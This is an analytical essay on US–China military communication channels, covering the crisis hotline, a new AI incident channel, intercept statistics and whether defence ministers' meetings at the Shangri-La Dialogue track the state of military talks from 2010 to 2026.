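Signing a new text may not change much. In September 2015 the two defence ministries agreed an annex on using the telephone link to notify each other in a crisis, but China still did not answer the Pentagon's call in February 2023. A new text would be more useful if it committed each side to answering within a fixed time, or set up a link between the officers who command the forces involved.

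### The AI incident channel

The Washington summit also produced an agreement on a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). News reports often mention it alongside the military memorandum, but the two arrangements are separate and different officials handle them. The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. The two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American spokesman for the talks.

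Bessent said in November that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). An accident with a military AI system could conceivably fall under the AI channel or the memorandum.

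The next round of the AI dialogue was due by November according to the White House, and in November according to the Chinese version. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. It had not taken place by 17 November, when EconoTimes published its report. On 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate more about AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not describe a session of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December.

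The two countries had already made one commitment on AI that plainly concerned their armed forces. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of principle created no channel and no way to check that either side complied.

### Whether talks should have conditions

American officials say military talks should continue during any dispute because they matter most when relations are bad. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, said at the 2023 meeting that dialogue "is not a reward. It is a necessity." On this view, ships and aircraft will keep meeting near China, and a collision is more likely to escalate if the crews' superiors can't reach each other.

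Beijing treats military talks as part of the wider US–China relationship. Around 2010, Chinese officers regularly named three obstacles to better military ties: arms sales to Taiwan, American surveillance near China's coast, and US laws limiting contact with the PLA. On this reasoning, if China continued talks as usual after a large arms sale, Washington would conclude that the sale had no consequences. The current wording is softer. In October 2026, Chen Xi said military ties should contribute to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *Chinese military to work with U.S. side to strengthen cooperation, manage differences* (2026)).

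China also objects to the safety rules themselves. US forces patrol near China far more than the PLA patrols near the United States, so rules that make encounters safer mainly benefit the United States and may encourage it to patrol more. People sometimes compare this to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. At the 2023 Dialogue, Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from waters near China.

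There is little evidence that talks encourage patrols, though the objection is reasonable in theory. If they did, American flights should have dropped noticeably after China cut off talks in August 2022. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a Beijing think tank with no reason to favor the Pentagon, counted roughly 1,200 sorties by large US reconnaissance aircraft over that sea in 2021 and about 1,000 in each of 2022 and 2023. That is a small fall in a rough count, and it could have had many causes. The United States patrolled these waters long before the 2014 rules and would almost certainly continue without them.

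The United States has not always followed its own principle. It suspended military contacts after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and cut them back in 2001, when China held the crew of an American surveillance plane that had collided with a Chinese fighter. In 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise because of Chinese military construction in the South China Sea. It has been more consistent since then, perhaps partly because the Pentagon now worries more about an accident.

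Beijing has also become more selective about cutting off talks. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan, far more than the package that caused the 2010 break. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held exercises around the island, but it does not appear to have cancelled the regular military talks. Its restraint has not been tested on that scale since. According to Geo News, Trump said after visiting Beijing in May 2026 that he was holding back a further package worth about $14 billion, which he called a "very good negotiating chip". If he releases it, Beijing's response will show more about how strong the channel is than the calm of 2026 does.

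### Declined requests and risky intercepts

In May 2023 a senior Pentagon official said that since 2021 China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for conversations between senior leaders, several for regular dialogues and nearly ten for working-level meetings.

The other figures concern intercepts, in which one side's fighters fly up to the other's aircraft to identify them or warn them off. Intercepts are legal and usually uneventful. The Pentagon counts only those it considers "coercive and risky", for example because a fighter came too close or released flares in an aircraft's path. In October 2023, as it prepared to publish its annual report to Congress on China's military, it said it had recorded more than 180 such intercepts of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous ten years. Including incidents involving allies and partners, the total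 was nearly 300.

Some of these encounters were dangerous. On 24 October 2023, a Chinese fighter came within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber at night over the South China Sea, according to Indo-Pacific Command. During the 2023 Dialogue, a Chinese destroyer crossed about 150 yards in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

American officials reported a clear drop in risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met that November, and the Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress also described a decline. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a later total to compare with the 180, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

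The dates fit poorly with Washington's account, in which Chinese pilots took more risks after China stopped talking and became more careful once talks resumed, although the combined figures seem to support it. The surge in risky flying began in the autumn of 2021, almost a year before Pelosi went to Taiwan, while the Defence Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA were both still meeting. The decline began in late 2023, months before the MMCA, where officers review such incidents, met again in April 2024. More probably, China's leaders decided to calm relations with the United States, and that decision led to both the safer flying and the return of the talks.

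The figures also come entirely from the Pentagon, which decided which intercepts were risky and did not say how many flights its aircraft made. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the risk per flight rose. China would count differently, and it blames the American flights. The number of declined requests depends partly on how often the Americans asked, since repeated requests for the same meeting can each count as a refusal. The Pentagon also gave no figure for the requests that China accepted.

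The intercept figures are still a useful record of how Chinese pilots behaved, because the Pentagon released photographs and video of some incidents and stricter counting alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. But they are weak evidence that working-level talks make pilots more careful. The case for those talks depends more on what happens after a collision, which counts of near misses cannot measure.

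## When the defence ministers met and when they did not

A common claim is that the state of the military channel decides whether the ministers meet at the Dialogue. Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from readouts, the short accounts that each ministry publishes afterwards. A readout is good evidence that a subject came up but poor evidence of how much time it took, because each side leaves out what doesn't suit it.

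### From Gates to Shanahan

Robert Gates had no Chinese minister to meet in June 2010. China had broken off military contacts in January and sent only a deputy chief of staff to Singapore. But no Chinese defence minister had ever attended the Dialogue, so Gates would probably have had no counterpart there even if contacts had continued. In his speech, Gates said that stopping talks over arms sales to Taiwan made little sense because the United States had been selling arms to the island for decades. He met Liang Guanglie that October at a conference of Asian defence ministers in Hanoi, and Liang invited him to Beijing.

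Gates and Liang met again in Singapore on 3 June 2011, five months after Gates's trip to Beijing. The meeting was friendly and produced little news. Gates, who retired at the end of that month, told the conference that military relations had improved steadily. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff visited China in July.

China sent no minister to the next seven editions, but the two countries' defence ministers still met in each other's capitals. Liang visited Washington in May 2012, weeks before he missed the Dialogue. Chuck Hagel visited Beijing in April 2014, the month before Wang Guanzhong attacked his speech in Singapore. James Mattis went to Beijing in June 2018, shortly after that year's Dialogue.

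Wei Fenghe met Patrick Shanahan, the acting US defence secretary, for about 20 minutes on 31 May 2019. Shanahan gave him a book of photographs and satellite images showing North Korean ships transferring oil in waters near China, in breach of UN sanctions. The Pentagon described the talks as constructive and said they covered military exchanges and enforcement of the sanctions. The Chinese account gave more prominence to Taiwan. Shanahan withdrew as the nominee for the permanent post less than three weeks later, and his successor, Mark Esper, met Wei in Bangkok that November.

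### Austin's three Chinese counterparts

Lloyd Austin took office in January 2021 but did not speak to a Chinese defence minister until April 2022. According to press reports at the time, the Pentagon had first asked for Xu Qiliang, a general and vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Beijing had offered the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, instead. Washington eventually accepted Wei, who had the same protocol rank as Austin but less authority over the armed forces.

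Austin and Wei met in Singapore on 10 June 2022. They had planned to talk for half an hour but talked for nearly an hour, much of it about Taiwan. The Pentagon said Austin had asked the PLA to take a more active part in crisis communication and had urged China to avoid destabilising acts towards Taiwan. The Chinese spokesman said Wei had warned that the PLA would not hesitate to go to war, whatever the cost, if anyone split Taiwan from China. Both sides thought the meeting worthwhile. Eight weeks later, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei, China cancelled three sets of military talks.

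The ministers themselves were soon talking again. Austin and Wei met for about 90 minutes in Siem Reap, Cambodia, on 22 November 2022, months before the cancelled talks resumed. Austin complained about dangerous flying by Chinese pilots, and Wei's side blamed Washington for the state of relations. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in Bali eight days earlier.

By the 2023 Dialogue, Li Shangfu had replaced Wei as defence minister. The Pentagon invited Li in early May to meet Austin in Singapore, and Beijing declined at the end of the month. In Tokyo on 1 June, Austin called the refusal unfortunate (Yamaguchi, 2023, *US defense secretary calls China's refusal to meet unfortunate*). China said Li would not talk to Austin while Li was under US sanctions. Washington had imposed them in September 2018, when Li ran the PLA's equipment department, because China had bought Russian fighter aircraft and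 air-defence missiles.

American officials correctly replied that the sanctions did not prevent Li from meeting Austin. China objected on grounds of status, because its minister would be sitting down as an equal with a government that had blacklisted him. Asked in May about lifting the sanctions, Biden said the matter was under negotiation, but the State Department said the next day that it had no plan to lift them.

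The sanctions were probably a real grievance but not the whole reason China refused talks. Wei was under no sanctions in February 2023, when China declined a call from Austin about the balloon. Ministers' talks also did not resume as soon as Li left office that October.

Li and Austin shook hands at the opening dinner on 2 June but had no substantive conversation. The next morning Austin told the conference that a cordial handshake was no substitute for real engagement. He also called open lines of communication with China "essential" (Yeo, 2023, *Austin seeks meeting with China, says ‘right time to talk is now’*).

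On the same day, 3 June, the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* was sailing through the Taiwan Strait with a Canadian frigate. A Chinese destroyer overtook it on the left and cut across its bow at about 150 yards. The *Chung-Hoon* held its course and slowed to ten knots to avoid a collision. The Chinese ship later crossed in front again at about 2,000 yards. A Canadian television crew aboard the frigate filmed the encounter. China's Eastern Theatre Command said its forces had acted lawfully and accused the two navies of stirring up trouble.

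The timing gave Austin a vivid example for his argument, but a meeting the evening before probably would not have changed anything. Li did not command the destroyer, and since he publicly objected to any foreign warships near China, he might well have also defended the manoeuvre to Austin in private.

Austin first spoke to Li's successor, Dong Jun, by video on 16 April 2024. They discussed Ukraine, North Korea, the South China Sea and Taiwan (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). An American official said that China had asked for nothing in return for resuming the exchanges and that the United States had offered nothing.

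Austin and Dong then met in Singapore on 31 May for about 75 minutes. China had just held large exercises around Taiwan after Lai Ching-te's inauguration as president. Austin said Beijing should not use a democratic transfer of power as a pretext for coercion, and Dong called Taiwan the core of China's core interests. The Pentagon announced that the theatre commanders would speak in the coming months and that the crisis communications working group would meet by the end of the year. Biden and Xi had already agreed in principle to the commanders' call, and the ministers scheduled it.

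Dong turned Austin down that November at a conference of Asian defence ministers in Laos. China cited arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson reported that a senior American official doubted this, pointing out that Beijing had previously given sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit as reasons not to talk. Those were separate disputes at different times, so the list hardly proves that the latest reason was false. Washington had also approved nearly $2 billion of arms for Taiwan the month before. But Austin had only two months left in office, and Beijing may have seen little point in another meeting with him.

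### Hegseth and Dong

Pete Hegseth's first speech at the Dialogue, in May 2025, was the harshest on China by a US defence secretary in years. He said that Beijing was "credibly preparing" to use force and that the threat "could be imminent", according to the Pentagon's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth at the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2025). He also said that Xi had ordered the PLA to be capable of invading Taiwan by 2027. He alluded to Dong's absence, saying that "we are here this morning, and somebody else isn't". China's foreign ministry protested against the speech.

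The two men nevertheless spoke by video that September. The Pentagon said Hegseth told Dong that the United States did not seek conflict with China or a change of its government. Dong warned against using Taiwan to contain China.

They first met formally in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025, at another conference of defence ministers. The meeting lasted about 75 minutes, and Hegseth raised serious concerns about Chinese naval activity around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Voices Concern Over China’s Naval Activity Near Taiwan* (2025). In the Chinese readout, excerpted in The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump Xi meet*, Dong called for more policy-level dialogue to "enhance trust and dispel uncertainty".

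Hegseth and Dong spoke again the next evening. Hegseth then announced that they had agreed to set up military channels and that relations had "never been better", as AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* reported. The announcement made the agreement sound newer than it was, since the two militaries already had several channels. The Defence Policy Coordination Talks resumed that December and may have been among the meetings Hegseth had promised would come soon.

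In May 2026 Hegseth accompanied Donald Trump to Beijing and sat in on his talks with Xi. Hegseth's chat with Dong at the state banquet was friendlier than Li's handshake with Austin in 2023, but it was not a formal meeting either.

Two weeks later Hegseth gave a very different speech in Singapore from his 2025 one, in which he had spoken repeatedly of "Communist China". He did not use the phrase in 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Does Pete Hegseth’s volte-face on China reflect an America in decline?*, noted that Hegseth attacked China less and did not mention Taiwan. As one of the Chinese delegates, Zhou had an interest in presenting the change as a retreat.

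Hegseth's tone changed more than his substance. Hegseth (2026), in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue*, still spoke of "rightful alarm" at China's military build-up and promised a strong defence of the western Pacific. He called the new manner "strong, quiet, clear". He also said the two sides were meeting more often and described military talks as a "practical guardrail", a view close to Austin's. He was less keen on conferences and told his hosts that the region needed "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs".

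A formal visit to China seemed possible that autumn. On 6 November Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on United States–China Relations, an American non-profit, told a forum in Hainan by video that Hegseth and Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command might soon go. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, cited a Hong Kong newspaper's report that Paparo's visit would be the first by the top American commander in the Pacific since 2015. Mattis was the last defence secretary to make a separate trip, in 2018.

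The visit does not appear to have happened by early December. Dong was in Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, so he could not have met Hegseth in Shenzhen when Trump and Xi held their summit there. When a reporter asked on 26 November whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary, the defence ministry's spokesman said only that the two militaries had regular exchanges and that relations were generally stable, according to 邢 (2026), *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* ("Transcript of the defence ministry's regular press conference, November 2026").

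Hegseth may not hold the post for much longer. On 3 December Trump denied a *Washington Post* report that he had asked allies about possible replacements. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and are considering impeaching Hegseth over the war with Iran, according to *Trump denies report he is considering replacing Defense Secretary Hegseth* (杨, 2026). Beijing therefore has some reason to wait before hosting him.

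### Do the meetings track the channel?

If meetings at the Dialogue track military communication, the ministers should meet when talks are open and not when they are closed. In the table, talks are "open" if most of the regular ones were going ahead in the months before the Dialogue.

| Year | Were talks open beforehand? | Did China's minister attend? | Did the ministers meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
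| 2010 | No | No | No |
| 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2022 | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | Mostly | No | No |
| 2026 | Yes | No | No |

The years 2011, 2023 and 2024 support the claim best. The ministers met in 2011 and 2024 after talks had resumed, and Li refused to meet in 2023 while talks were largely cut off, although the sanctions on him could also explain his refusal. The 2019 meeting fits the claim too, but talks had not recently stopped or resumed, so the meeting did not follow a change. The lack of a meeting in 2010 also fits, but China had not yet sent a minister to the dialogue.

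The year 2022 fits too, since talks were mostly open and the ministers met. But a meeting can reveal little about the future. The ministers had a long conversation in June, and by August it was clear that the channel was not secure.

The claim fails in 2025 and 2026. Officers held maritime safety talks in April 2025 and again in Hawaii on the eve of the 2026 Dialogue, but China's defence minister did not come to Singapore in either year. If limited to years when the minister attends, the claim would fit all five cases, four meetings and one refusal. But it still couldn't explain why the minister stays away, and an observer who sees no meeting would still learn nothing about the channel.

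Eight cases can't prove much. Talks were closed in two of the eight years, and the ministers did not meet in four. If the two closed years had fallen at random, both would have been years without a meeting about 21 per cent of the time (6 of the 28 possible pairs). The narrower version, which covers five years with one refusal and one closed year, is no stronger as evidence, because the two would fall in the same year by chance 20 per cent of the time.

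The choice of years also makes the claim look stronger. From 2012 to 2018 the two militaries were generally in contact, yet their ministers never met at the Dialogue because China did not send one. Including those seven years raises the chance of the same coincidence to 52 per cent (55 of 105 pairs). The evidence is weaker still because these calculations treat the years as independent, although one quarrel can affect several years.

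The claim does not fit well with what happened elsewhere. Austin and Wei met in Cambodia in 2022 even though three sets of talks were cancelled, and Dong refused to meet Austin in Laos in 2024 although nearly all of them were running.

A rival explanation is that the two countries' leaders decide when relations should improve, and the ministers' meetings and working-level talks follow. The Cambodia meeting came eight days after Biden met Xi. The Kuala Lumpur meeting came the day after Trump and Xi held talks in South Korea, as Malay Mail's *‘Relationship never been better’* (2025) noted. In 2024 the ministers' call, their meeting in Singapore and the return of the regular talks all followed the summit at Woodside.

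Officials also seem to save military agreements for summits. Days before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (The Star, 2026) cited sources who said the two sides had been discussing better communication channels. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

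Some cases don't fit this explanation. Dong refused Austin within days of a summit between Biden and Xi in Lima, and he stayed away from Singapore two weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing. The link may also be weaker than it looks, because leaders usually meet at the big economic summits in the autumn, and the Asian defence ministers' conference falls at about the same time. A ministers' meeting there will often come soon after a leaders' summit whatever the cause. The Dialogue, held around the start of June, usually has no such summit just before it. Leaders' decisions are probably a better explanation of why talks resume than the channel is of why ministers meet, but they don't explain every refusal.
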